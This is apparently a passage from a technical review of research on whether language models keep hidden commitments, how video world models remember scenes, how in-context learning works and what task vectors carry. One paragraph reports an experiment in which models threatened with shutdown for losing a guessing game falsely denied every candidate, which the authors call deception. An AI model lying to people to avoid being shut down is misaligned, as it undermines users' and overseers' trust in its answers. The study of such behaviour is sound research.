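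In the games in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* (2026), one model was told to secretly select a number or an entity from ten candidates while another asked yes-or-no questions, and the apparent target shifted from turn to turn. Shkolnikov found similar shifts when nothing had established a choice, and almost none when the choice was in the context. The shifts in the games therefore don't show that a stored belief changed, because the model may never have stored one.

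In *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*, Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) turned the argument into a proof. Suppose the conversation so far fits both *planet* and *puzzle*, and the user guesses A. The host has to say yes if its word is *planet* and no if it is *puzzle*. A host that reads only the conversation has the same probability of saying yes in both cases, so it cannot be reliably right in both. The proof assumes that the secret can differ while the conversation stays the same, so it does not apply to a host that always picks *planet*, which could answer consistently without any private memory.

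### Testing for a commitment through answers alone

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, used a test that needs no access to activations. Their paper first appeared under the title *LLMs Do Not Have Human-Like Working Memory*. A model is told to think of a number from 1 to 10, a standard reply confirms that it has one, and a question asks whether the number is i. Each trial contains only one such question. If an honest host really has a number, its chances of answering yes to the ten questions must add up to one:

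P(yes to 1) + P(yes to 2) + … + P(yes to 10) = 1

The researchers asked each question 200 times. For 11 of 17 models, released in 2024 and 2025, the sum was below 0.05. These models almost always answered no, whichever number the question named. This would make sense if they guessed separately each time, because any one number is probably wrong.

A sum near one doesn't prove a commitment either. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o reached 1.085 on ten numbers, with 7 contributing 0.605. A host with a number in mind would score one on every range, but GPT-4o's sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. With almost all randomness switched off, GPT-4o answered yes to 7 in about 90% of trials, so a strong shared preference for 7 can look like a secret choice.

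Other tests check for contradictions. In a second game, Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4o up to 250 questions comparing its secret object with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o avoided contradicting itself in 13.5% of games, while GPT-4o mini contradicted itself in every game. They attribute the failures mainly to the absence of a hidden object, but their own control weakens this explanation. When they told GPT-4o the object at every step and gave it the correct order of all objects by size, weight and so on, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Many of the contradictions must have come from mistakes in the comparisons.

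Kocakir and Ugurdag played a number-guessing game with ChatGPT Voice on 26 November 2026. The host picks a five-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it reports how many digits are right and in the right place, and how many are right but in the wrong place. There are 27,216 such numbers, and a computer worked out after every answer which ones were still possible.

In all five games, ChatGPT wrote that it had picked a number, but its answers became contradictory between the fourth and seventh turns. In one game, its first six answers ruled out every number except 73685. When the researchers' program guessed 73685, ChatGPT replied that only two digits were right. When asked for its number at the end, ChatGPT gave one in four of the games, and each contradicted between four and eight of its answers. In the fifth game, it replied that it had forgotten. The product's long-term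 memory feature was on throughout and made no visible difference.

Scoring a five-digit guess is error-prone, so a host with a real number but poor arithmetic could also contradict itself. A host without a fixed number can also play consistently. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated one that picks a new number every turn, always one that fits all its earlier answers, and scores the guess against it. It never contradicts itself, and games against it last 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games against an honest host. Consistent play therefore doesn't prove that a host has committed to a number, but rerunning the game from the same point can, because a host with a fixed number will name the same one every time.

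### Giving the model somewhere to write

Baldelli and colleagues ran a version of this test. After four turns of hangman, they split the conversation into several copies. In one copy, they asked for the secret word. In the others, they asked about candidate words one at a time, all of which fit the game so far. The host passed if it confirmed the word it had named and rejected the rest. They used the same test on a simulated patient with a hidden illness, of the kind a medical student might use to practise diagnosis.

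The table shows the share of 50 runs that each model passed, with hangman first and the patient second. Some hosts could read only the conversation. Others could also read either all their earlier reasoning or a short private note that they had to rewrite every turn.

| Model | Conversation only | With all earlier reasoning | With a private note |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2% / 2% | 94% / 66% | 76% / 70% |
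| GPT-OSS 120B | 12% / 26% | 82% / 54% | 98% / 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 4% / 12% | 94% / 16% | 92% / 18% |
| Qwen3 235B | 12% / 14% | 98% / 82% | 100% / 56% |

The note usually took fewer than 100 tokens, about a tenth as many as the full reasoning. It helped much less when Qwen3 32B played the patient. In that role, the model often gave away the illness. Four existing memory systems, which save and retrieve parts of earlier conversations, passed at most 14% of hangman games. They saved entries such as the user's guess of the letter H, but not the secret word, which had never appeared in the conversation.

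In a November 2025 trial, Gemini 3 chose a word but could not read its choice in the next turn, because the software had discarded its reasoning. A summary of the first turn's reasoning showed that the model had chosen GALAXY. When the user asked whether the word contained an A, the reasoning in the second turn used JUNGLE, and Gemini answered no. ChatGPT with GPT-5.1 and Claude with Sonnet 4.5 also answered as if they had a word. When Baldelli and colleagues pressed them, all three models replied that they had none.

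According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, OpenAI now lets developers pass a model's earlier reasoning back to it, and newer Claude models keep theirs by default. Such a model can keep a secret from the user by writing it in its reasoning, but it later reads the secret from a record that the user cannot see.

In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) made the models write their chosen object in a separate field on every turn. They then made copies of the game and asked about a different remaining object in each. In the neutral version, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 235B never denied all the candidates. When the instructions added that the model would be shut down if it lost, Gemini did so in 27% of games and Qwen in 42%. Marioriyad and colleagues call this deception, but the models filled in the field again in every copy, so a model might have switched to another object instead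 of falsely denying the one it had. The score counts only the yes and no answers, so it doesn't distinguish these cases. Either way, having a choice in the context did not guarantee that the model's answers would match it.

Activations can hold a choice that isn't in the text yet, at least for a short time. *Hidden Commitment* (2026) studied models given two documents that supported different answers. A direction in a Qwen model's activations indicated which document the answer would follow, scoring 0.994, where guessing would give 0.5. When the researchers swapped the order of the documents, the direction still tracked the one the model used. This worked while the model was producing its answer, but the same kind of information was much harder to read at the end of the prompt. The result shows that the choice can be decoded, and it fits with the number games, in which a choice can form during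 the answer without having existed several turns before. A later section covers a similar case, in which a model is told to think of a sport while writing about something else.

### Genie 3 and the word "emergent"

The same question applies to video models. Google DeepMind's Genie 3 generates an environment from a text description and lets a user move through it at 24 frames per second. In their announcement, *Genie 3*, Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) report that its environments stay largely consistent for several minutes and that its visual memory goes back as far as one minute. In one example, the trees beside a building look the same after going out of view and returning. They write that "Genie 3's consistency is an emergent capability."

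Calling an ability "emergent" in the usual sense requires comparing smaller and larger models, and the announcement includes no such comparison. It contrasts Genie 3 with methods that need an explicit 3D representation of a scene, so "emergent" here seems to mean that Genie 3 learned to stay consistent from its training, without anyone building such a representation into it. Google DeepMind had already reported in 2024 that the previous version, Genie 2, could remember parts of a scene that had gone out of view and draw them accurately later.

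Access to earlier frames explains much of this. Genie 3 takes into account what it has already generated when it produces each frame. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give the example of a user who returns to a place after one minute, when the model needs information from 1,440 frames earlier. The model therefore has a record of the trees, provided it can still access those frames or something computed from them.

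The model still has to find the right part of that record and use it. If the user returns to the same spot and looks in the same direction, copying the old frame would be enough. If the user comes back from the other side of the building, copying would put the trees in the wrong place, so the model needs to work out how they look from there. Accurate images from new viewpoints would therefore be better evidence that the model represents the scene than accurate images from old ones, but many learned rules about how pictures change with camera movement could produce the same images.

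To decide between these explanations, researchers could change a tree in the stored frames and check whether the changed tree returns. They could then look for the layout of the scene in the activations, alter it there and see whether the next frames change to match. Parker-Holder and Fruchter report no experiment of this kind. They also don't say how many earlier frames the model can read, whether it compresses them, how it selects the relevant ones, or whether its training included many return visits. We can accept the one-minute memory as a description of behaviour, but without these details we cannot tell which internal process produces it.

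### Video models with a built-in memory

Newer research systems deliberately add a memory, which makes it clearer what they hold. Garcin, Walker and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Pixel Histories* that most interactive video models can read only a few seconds of earlier footage because video takes up so much computing memory. Some systems store old frames and retrieve those that look relevant, but each frame shows the scene from only one side, and the right frame becomes harder to find as more are stored.

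Their own system, PERSIST, works more like a video game. At each step, one network generates a 3D grid of the surroundings, centred on the user, and another predicts the camera's position and direction. The software then projects the grid onto the screen, and a third network turns the projection into a picture, adding texture, lighting and other details. The system can start from a single image, but training it requires the true 3D layout and camera position, which the researchers obtained from a simulated environment.

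Garcin and colleagues report that PERSIST has better spatial memory, more consistent geometry and greater stability over long runs than models that use recent frames or retrieve old ones. Human viewers in a study also preferred it. Since the grid covers a fixed region around the user, PERSIST's memory should be limited more by distance than by time.

Wei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Implicit Memory for Video World Models*, used a compressed memory without an explicit 3D grid. Their system, GIM-World, first discards earlier frames that add little to the others. A small network then condenses the rest into a fixed number of vectors, which the video generator uses along with the user's actions. This takes less than 0.3% of the generator's running time.

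A compressed memory could fill up with surface details such as colours. To prevent this, Wei and colleagues added a training task in which another network used the memory and an earlier camera position to predict what a separate model trained on 3D scenes would extract from that view. The memory therefore had to contain information about the geometry. The extra network, which the researchers removed after training, was in effect a probe trained together with the memory. This joint training encourages the geometry to be decodable but doesn't by itself make the generator use it.

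The tests of GIM-World used first-person and third-person clips of about three minutes each. The model was given roughly the first quarter of a clip and generated the rest using the original's sequence of actions. It did better than systems with stored frames and systems with other compressed memories on consistency with the footage it was given, response to actions, and geometry. Four of the competing systems used the same underlying video model, training data and memory size as GIM-World, so the difference probably comes from how the memory works.

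The memory in GIM-World is still a summary of earlier frames, much as the key-value cache is a processed form of a text. PERSIST instead generates the 3D surroundings from random noise before it draws the picture, so its state can include an object behind the camera that no frame has shown. Garcin and colleagues observed processes that continued to develop off screen. Users can also edit the 3D scene in the middle of a run and see the change in the video, which shows that the output depends on this state. PERSIST thus has the kind of hidden state that the hangman hosts lacked.

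## Learning from examples in the context: recognising a task or learning a new one

To repeat an earlier detail, a model only has to find it in the context, but to learn from examples, it has to give an answer that the context doesn't contain. When a language model reads "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", it can continue with "Polish". The two examples only show that the next word should be a nationality rather than, say, a profession, so Curie's nationality has to come from the weights. In Yang and colleagues' made-up language, the examples also had to supply the endings.

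In-context learning could be recognition, in which the model uses the examples to identify a task it learned in training, or learning, in which it uses them to work out a relation that its weights don't contain. Brown and colleagues left this question open for GPT-3. Either could be a genuine process in the causal sense, but only the second is what people usually mean by learning.

### Selecting a task by Bayesian inference

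The example with Einstein and Curie comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, who explained in-context learning as recognition. They start from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography, for example, tends to go from a name to a nationality to a profession. They call such a hidden pattern a concept. A model that predicts text well has to infer the concept from what it has read so far, and it can do the same with a list of examples. For a finite set of concepts, the prediction is

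p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt)

where the sum runs over all concepts from training. Each concept makes its own prediction, and the prompt determines how much weight that prediction gets.

Suppose there are only two concepts, "name, then nationality" and "name, then profession", and the second is four times as common in the training text, so the nationality concept starts with a probability of 0.2. Suppose also that the correct nationality has a probability of 0.5 under the nationality concept and 0.05 under the profession concept, for Einstein, Gandhi and Curie alike. After the example about Einstein, the two concepts have weights of 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04, which gives the nationality concept a probability of 71%. The example about Gandhi raises this to 96%. The probability of "Polish" for Curie rises from 14% without examples to 48%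 with both. The examples shift probability from one familiar pattern to another without teaching the model anything about nationalities.

A list of examples may jump from "German" straight to "Mahatma Gandhi", which ordinary text such as a biography rarely does. Xie and colleagues proved that a model can still infer the right concept from enough examples if each one provides more information about the concept than the unnatural jumps remove. The proof assumes that the concept was in the training distribution. In experiments on a small synthetic data set, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples, and the ability depended on the training data having hidden concepts. Larger models also did better than smaller ones that predicted the training text equally well, which the theory doesn't explain because it deals only with the data.

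### Gradient descent inside the activations

Two groups proposed in 2022 that a transformer can instead fit a small model to the examples while it processes them. The small model would exist only in the activations, and the layers would improve it by gradient descent, the method developers use to train networks. Gradient descent calculates how the error changes with each weight, then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error.

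Take the rule y = w·x and the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4). With half the squared error as the loss,

L(w) = ½(w − 2)² + ½(2w − 4)²

the slope is (w − 2) + 2(2w − 4) = 5w − 10. At w = 0 it is −10, so one step of size 0.1 gives w = 0 − 0.1 × (−10) = 1. For a new input of 3, the fitted rule predicts 3. The true rule, w = 2, gives 6, so one step covers half the distance. Two more steps give w = 1.5 and w = 1.75.

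An attention head can produce the same number. Leave out the softmax, use each example's input as its key and its output as its value, and use the new input as the query. With a scaling factor of 0.1, the head computes

0.1 × (2 × 1 × 3 + 4 × 2 × 3) = 0.1 × 30 = 3

Each term is an example's output multiplied by the match between its input and the new input. The sum equals the prediction after one step of gradient descent, although the head never calculates w.

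von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for linear rules in general. They also trained a single attention layer without softmax on such problems, with a new random rule every time. The trained layer made almost the same predictions as one step of gradient descent, even when they scaled the inputs differently from those in training. Deeper networks did better than plain gradient descent because they learned to correct for the curvature of the error.

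In *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022) proved that a transformer with softmax can also carry out a step of gradient descent, and another method that updates an exact solution one example at a time. When they trained a 16-layer transformer on noiseless problems, its predictions were closest to the exact best fit and clearly further from those of a single gradient step. With other depths and noisier data, the networks resembled other methods. Probes could recover the fitted weights from the later layers. This suggests that the networks compute something like those weights, but it shows only that the weights can be decoded.

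### What a transformer can do and what a language model does

Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, separate the claim that some set of weights makes a transformer perform gradient descent on its examples from the claim that ordinary training on text produces such weights. The proofs and toy experiments support only the first claim.

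The toy networks trained only on lists of inputs and outputs from the family of problems that the researchers later tested, whereas a language model trains on text that mostly has no such structure. Shen and colleagues also point out that the query and key matrices von Oswald and colleagues built by hand would be more than 99.99% zeros in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, whose real matrices contain far fewer values near zero. However, an equivalent construction in a rotated activation space would have few zeros, which weakens this objection.

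Their argument from order is better. Gradient descent on a whole set of examples adds up their contributions, so the order makes no difference, but language models often give different answers when the same examples come in a different order. Shen and colleagues gave LLaMA-7B eight labelled news items in ten different orders, and its outputs varied differently from those of copies they had trained on the same items. This rules out an exact match with gradient descent on the whole set, but it doesn't rule out every procedure that updates an estimate one example at a time. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their findings to "only explain a limited part of a complex process".

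### The context as an implicit weight update

Another account applies to every transformer. The feed-forward part of a layer begins by multiplying its input by a matrix of weights, W. Let a be the output of attention for a question without examples, and a′ the output for the same question with examples. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) consider the change

ΔW = W(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

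If W is replaced by W + ΔW, the layer gives the same output without the examples as the original layer gives with them. For instance, if W leaves its input unchanged, a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1), then the change ΔW adds the first number to the second, which turns (1, 0) into (1, 1). ΔW is a rank-1 matrix, meaning that all its rows are multiples of a single row, and it is the smallest change that makes the two outputs match.

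Dherin and colleagues state plainly that no weight update takes place in the hardware, so the examples don't retrain the model, even for a moment. The formula also gives a different update for each question, so it doesn't describe one retrained model that has learned the task. It holds for any prompt and any weights, including the random weights of an untrained network, which learns nothing from examples. Dherin and colleagues show that the updates for successive tokens can be written as gradient descent, but they concede that the same is true of any series of additive changes. They recovered gradient descent on the actual task only with specially chosen weights and attention without softmax.

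Equivalences of this kind are fairly common. Yao, Jia and colleagues (2026) proved in *Context-Adaptive Inference* that adjusting a model's parameters to the context is equivalent to letting the context steer a fixed model when the error is squared, the output layer is linear and the features are fixed. Researchers can use such proofs to apply results from one field to another, but not to identify the process inside a particular model.

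### Do these accounts compete?

Akyürek and colleagues refer to the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of analysis: what a system computes, the steps it follows, and the parts that carry out those steps. The Bayesian account is mainly about the first level and gradient descent about the second, while circuits such as the induction circuit belong to the third. The implicit update restates the result in other terms and is compatible with all three.

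The two examples from earlier show how accounts at different levels can agree. A Bayesian estimate that starts from the assumption that w is probably near zero is

w = 10 / (5 + λ)

where 10 is the sum of the products x·y, 5 is the sum of the squared inputs, and λ grows with the noise in the data and with confidence in the starting assumption. With λ = 5, the estimate is w = 1, exactly the result of one gradient step. Other data separate the two. For the examples (1, 2) and (3, 6), one gradient step gives w = 2 and the Bayesian estimate gives w = 20/15, or about 1.33. So a claim that a network takes exactly one gradient step does conflict with a claim that it computes exactly this estimate. But a network that takes several well-chosen steps could approximate the Bayesian answer, and both descriptions would then be correct.

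Recognition and learning are competing explanations, because a model that can only select from its training tasks must fail on any other task. A Bayesian model could be doing either, since inference over a short list of trained tasks amounts to recognition, while inference over every possible value of w amounts to learning w from the examples.

### Transformers trained on Markov chains

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) is the most detailed study of this contrast. The researchers trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probability of the next state depends only on the current state. Every chain had ten states and its own table of 100 transition probabilities. Before training, the researchers drew K such tables at random and kept them fixed. Each training sequence came from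 one of these K chains, and the network had to predict the next state at every position.

A smaller case shows the available strategies. Let the states be A, B and C, and the sequence so far "A B A B A C A B A". A generalising network uses only the statistics of the sequence itself. With one-point statistics, it counts how often each state occurs, which gives B a probability of 3/9, or 33%. With two-point statistics, it counts what follows the current state. B has followed A three times out of four, so it gets 75%. (The ideal predictors in the study also include a small correction for short sequences.)

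A memorising network instead works out which training chain the sequence comes from and uses that chain's table. Suppose there are two training chains. From A, the first goes to B 90% of the time and to C 10% of the time, while the second goes to B 20% of the time and to C 80% of the time. Both always return to A. The sequence is about 11 times more likely under the first chain, so the network gives that chain a probability of 92% and predicts B with a probability of 84%. A memorising network, too, can use one-point or two-point statistics to identify the chain.

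Gibson and colleagues found four phases in training, one for each strategy. To trace the circuits behind them, they cut the connections between components one at a time, replacing the vector passed along each connection with its average.

| Phase | Circuit |
|---|---|
| Generalising, one-point | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and a feed-forward part turns the frequencies into a prediction |
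| Generalising, two-point | An induction circuit finds earlier occurrences of the current state and averages the states that followed |
| Memorising, one-point | The first attention layer averages over the sequence, and the feed-forward parts use the result and the current state to retrieve a stored table |
| Memorising, two-point | The first layer encodes each pair of neighbouring states, the second attention layer averages the pairs, and the last feed-forward part uses the average and the current state to retrieve a stored table |

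The average in the two-point memorising circuit is a task vector, a kind of activation vector that also occurs in language models. Gibson and colleagues copied this vector from a run on a sequence from one chain into a run on a sequence from another. The network then predicted according to the first chain's table. So recognition in this network is a process that causally affects the output, not just a way of describing it.

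### Why familiar chains cannot tell the two apart

On a long sequence from the first training chain, a network that counts will find that B follows A about 90% of the time, and a network that identifies the chain will look up 90% in its stored table, so both make practically the same correct predictions. New sequences from the same chain don't distinguish them, because a network that has memorised the chain predicts those well too. Recognition needs less evidence than counting, so it has an advantage on short sequences, but a high score on familiar chains reveals little about which method a network uses.

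A chain that was not in the training set distinguishes the two networks. Suppose a third chain goes from A to B half the time. The counting network's estimate will settle on 50%. The memorising network can only use its two stored chains, and the second fits such a sequence better, so with enough evidence it will predict B after A with a probability of 20%. A longer sequence will only increase the weight on that wrong chain. When Gibson and colleagues tested their networks on newly drawn chains, those in the two-point generalising phase predicted about as well as an ideal counter, and those in the memorising phases did not generalise.

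A further limit of comparing a network's predictions with those of an ideal predictor is that different beliefs can produce the same prediction. Suppose one person is certain that a coin is fair, and another is certain that it has either two heads or two tails but doesn't know which. Both give heads a probability of 50% on the first toss. Asked to imagine a hundred tosses, the first will describe a mixture, and the second only heads or only tails. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, apply the same idea to transformers. They let the network continue a prompt many times and calculate which task would have produced each finished sequence. The spread of the results shows which tasks the network treats as possible, and it can differ between networks whose average predictions agree. In tests with random draws, linear rules and Markov chains, they again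 found that networks shift from memorising to generalising as training tasks become more varied, so that shift isn't an artefact of comparing predictions.

### Two thresholds and a temporary ability

Whether Gibson and colleagues' networks memorised or generalised depended on K, the number of chains. All the networks began by counting how often each state occurs. With fewer than about 94 chains, they then began memorising, first with one-point statistics and then gradually with two-point statistics. With more chains, they switched abruptly to two-point generalisation.

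The researchers explain this first threshold as a race between two circuits. The induction circuit takes about the same time to form regardless of the number of chains, while memorising takes longer when there are more chains. Further training then favours whichever circuit improved the predictions first. Near the threshold, networks that differed only in their random starting weights ended up either memorising or generalising, with few in between. When the researchers slowed down the learning of the generalising circuit, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorisation by including each chain's identity in the network's input, the threshold rose about tenfold. Neither intervention changed how many chains the network could store in principle, so limited storage cannot explain the first threshold.

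The second threshold, at roughly 7,000 chains, does appear to come from limited capacity. Between the two thresholds, a network first generalises and then loses this ability with further training. Memorising predicts the training chains better than counting does, so the memorising circuit eventually takes over. Testing the same network on new chains halfway through training and again at the end would therefore lead to opposite conclusions. The closer K is to the second threshold, the longer the takeover takes, and above it the network should generalise indefinitely. Gibson and colleagues extrapolated this threshold from how the takeover time grows, rather than observing it directly. A second estimate, based on the share of chains that the networks memorised, gave about 5,000. In a simplified version of the memorising circuit, removing one hidden layer from the part that turns the task vector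 into predictions lowered the threshold by a factor of ten.

The type of circuit also doesn't show whether a network is recognising a task or learning a new one. The stripped-down network generalised to new chains without an induction circuit when its task vector was large enough to hold all 100 transition probabilities and the training chains were varied enough. Researchers therefore need both a test on unfamiliar chains and an intervention on the circuit. The learning here is modest, because the new chains came from the same random distribution as the training chains, so the network only had to estimate new numbers for a familiar kind of rule. A language model that learns the endings of a made-up language may be doing much the same, since suffixes are familiar from training.

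### Random, abstract and flipped labels

Nobody can list all the tasks in a language model's training text, so researchers try to distinguish recognising a task from learning a new one by changing the labels in the examples. Suppose the task is to sort film reviews into positive and negative. Random labels keep the format and the possible answers but remove the relation between review and label, so the model can still recognise the task but cannot learn it from the examples. With abstract labels, such as letters or symbols, the model must learn which label goes with which kind of review. Flipped labels mark good reviews as negative and bad ones as positive, so the examples contradict the usual meaning of those words.

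Min and colleagues found in 2022 that random labels lowered accuracy only slightly, which suggested that models were recognising a task rather than learning a new one. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (2023) notes that most of those experiments used 16 examples and models with up to 13 billion weights. As models grew, accuracy tended to rise with correct labels but not with random ones, so the relation between inputs and labels came to matter more. Results with abstract labels improved with model size and the number of examples, but less on the harder task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another than on simpler tasks. The paper distinguishes task recognition from task learning, and its results suggest that language models do both, in proportions that depend on the model and the task.

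According to *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023), models the size of GPT-3 could eventually follow flipped labels, while smaller ones could not. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, tested eight open models with 1 to 12 billion weights and reached a similar conclusion about small models. LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct classified 90% of film reviews correctly without examples and 93% with eight correctly labelled ones. With eight examples whose labels were flipped, its accuracy fell to 47%. Measured by the normal meaning of the labels, its accuracy would have been near zero if it had fully adopted the flipped rule and near 90% if it had ignored the examples.

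Krishna Kumar concludes that examples can refine what a model learned in training but can't redefine what labels mean. The paper's main measure cannot support this, because it counts answers that match both the true label and the flipped one, which is impossible by definition. The accuracy figures support a weaker conclusion, that eight examples were too few. Accuracy fell slightly after one example and fell further as more were added, as we would expect if evidence for the flipped rule was building up. In Bayesian terms, if the odds against the flipped rule start at 10,000 to 1 and each example halves them, it takes 14 examples for the flipped rule to become more probable.

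Other results favour this reading. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) used a formula based on such updating to predict how strongly a model would follow flipped labels on financial news. The predictions correlated with the model's behaviour at 0.96 on data not used to fit the formula. The model needed considerably more examples to flip its labels than to take on a persona.

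*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that all the models it tested, including two with only about 1.2 and 1.3 billion weights, learned flipped labels on some tasks. This seems to contradict Krishna Kumar more directly, but the two papers use different standards. The 2025 paper counts it as learning when examples raise a model's agreement with the flipped labels. By that standard, Krishna Kumar's LLaMA model also learned, because its agreement rose from about 10% without examples to 53% with eight, but it didn't follow the new rule consistently.

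Even complete success with changed labels would not prove that a model had learned a new task. *Can In-context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-distribution Tasks?* (2024) points out that a model can label reviews "foo" or "bar" in two familiar steps. It first judges whether the review is positive, as it would with normal labels, and then looks up which label the examples gave to reviews of that kind. The model has to take the new pairing of label and meaning from the context, but it could already judge reviews.

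### Tasks outside the training distribution

The same paper also tested small transformers on unfamiliar tasks. When trained on one class of mathematical functions and tested on another, they behaved as if they had fitted the best function from their training class to the examples. For instance, a network that had trained only on rules of the form y = w·x and then read (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9) would fit w = 36/14, or about 2.57. It would therefore predict about 10.3 for an input of 4, instead of the 16 that squaring gives. This is learning, because the value of w comes from the examples, but training has fixed the range of rules that the network can learn.

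*A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models* (2026) gives a general upper bound on the expected error on new tasks. The bound is the error on the training tasks plus an amount proportional to the distance between the distributions of training and new tasks. The actual error can be smaller. A task that looks new to a researcher can also share a structure with the training tasks, which the paper mentions as a possible explanation when models appear to succeed outside their training distribution.

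The range of tasks a model can learn in context therefore depends on its training data, but that data need not be text. In *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (2026), training through self-play improved in-context learning on all six test tasks, which included looking up pairs, reversing a string and keeping track of a stack. Training on sequences from fixed random grammars made a model good at looking up pairs but weak on most of the other tasks, and training on the output of random programs had little effect. The model trained through self-play cannot have recognised these tasks from human writing. Self-play may still have included similar operations, so the result is better evidence for general procedures than for learning without relevant experience.

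Recognising a task also takes more than having the relevant facts in the weights. In *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026) studied prompts such as "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon," where the model has to infer that it should name the country and then recall it. They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial encyclopedia entries, in which filler words before each fact indicated its type. The network learned the facts but got almost none right when prompted with bare pairs that lacked the filler words. After further training on prompts that required it to infer the type of fact from examples, using only half the subjects, it could answer for the other half as well. It had already learned the facts about those subjects, and the further training taught it to retrieve them from examples. The training text of a real language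 model contains many lists and tables, which might teach the same step without separate training.

A task entirely absent from training poses a stricter problem for the Bayesian account, because its starting probability is zero and no number of examples can raise it. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026) argue in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* that a model can still carry out such a task by dividing it into familiar ones. For example, a long office job might never appear as a whole in the training text, even though extracting a field, converting a record and adding up the results all do. The model then has to recognise only one familiar subtask at a time, and the result of each step becomes the input for the next. Tong and colleagues proved a bound on the final error that adds up the errors of the steps, so a single unfamiliar or unstable step can ruin the final result. Their proof assumes that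 someone has already supplied a suitable division into steps, so it covers how a model could carry out a new combination of old tasks, but not how it would discover that combination from examples alone.

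## Task vectors: how activations can carry a task

A language model that reads "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →" and answers "Cairo" could refer back to the examples as it works out the answer, or it could first condense them into a representation of the task and then apply that to Egypt. In 2023, two research groups found good evidence of such a representation. Each took a vector from the activations of runs with examples and inserted it into a run without examples, and the model still did the task.

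### Moving a task between runs

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether the vector at the last arrow of such a prompt holds the task. An ordinary run can't settle this, because that vector may already contain information about Egypt and because later layers can still read the examples. Their procedure removes both problems:

1. The model reads several country–capital pairs and then a dummy query, such as "Chile →". The researchers save the vector at the last arrow after a certain layer.
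2. In a new run, the model reads only "Egypt →".
3. When this run reaches the same layer, the researchers replace the vector at the arrow with the saved one. The remaining layers then produce the answer.

If the model writes "Cairo", the saved vector must carry something about the task, since the new run contains no examples and Egypt never appeared in the old one. A vector that held only the answer to the dummy query would lead the model to write "Santiago".

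Hendel and colleagues called the saved vector a task vector. They tried 18 simple tasks with one-token answers on seven open models, and a middle layer worked best in all of them. These are some of the results for LLaMA 13B:

| Task | No examples | Task vector, no examples | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 17% | 84% | 86% |
| Word to antonym | 19% | 74% | 80% |
| Present to past tense | 1% | 100% | 98% |
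| English to French | 15% | 70% | 84% |
| Letter to previous letter | 5% | 34% | 50% |

Averaged over all tasks, the vector preserved about 80% to 90% of the accuracy that each model reached with examples.

In another test, they left the examples in the prompt but inserted the vector of a different task. The examples showed the past tense ("go → went"), while the vector came from examples of the *-ing* form ("go → going"). The model wrote the *-ing* form 95% of the time, although it still had access to the past-tense examples. This is strong evidence that the vector causes the model to perform the task it was taken from.

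The vector's contents are harder to determine. When Hendel and colleagues translated the French-to-English vector of LLaMA 13B into tokens, the top results included "English" and "translate", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The same method applied to Pythia 12B gave only common words and fragments such as "in" and "m", although the vector also worked in that model. The researchers did not explain how the model builds the vector or how the later layers use it.

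### Function vectors

Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, independently found a closely related vector. They started from the attention heads, because only heads can move information from the examples to the last position. For antonyms, they gave GPT-J prompts with pairs such as *hot* and *cold* and recorded each head's average output at the last token. Then they shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer showed any consistent relation, and restored the average output of one head at a time. The score of a head is

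p(correct answer | shuffled prompt, head restored) − p(correct answer | shuffled prompt)

They averaged each head's scores over many tasks and selected the ten highest-scoring of GPT-J's 448 heads. The function vector for antonyms is the sum of these heads' average outputs on antonym prompts. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) explains that a task vector comes directly from the residual stream, while a function vector contains only what a few selected heads contribute to it.

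Todd and colleagues gave the model a single word without examples and added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the layers. The model then produced the right antonym for 48.2% of words and the right capital for 83.2% of countries, counting only the words and countries it got right when it had ten examples. Over six tasks, function vectors raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 5.5% to 57.5% and Llama 2 70B's from 8.2% to 83.8%. However, *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) found that adding function vectors did not make Gemma 3 models do a task without examples, although function vectors and task vectors captured similar information.

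The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences that looked nothing like a list of examples, which is evidence that the same vector can be reused in different kinds of text. Given the prompt "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", GPT-J continued with the antonym 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% of the time with it.

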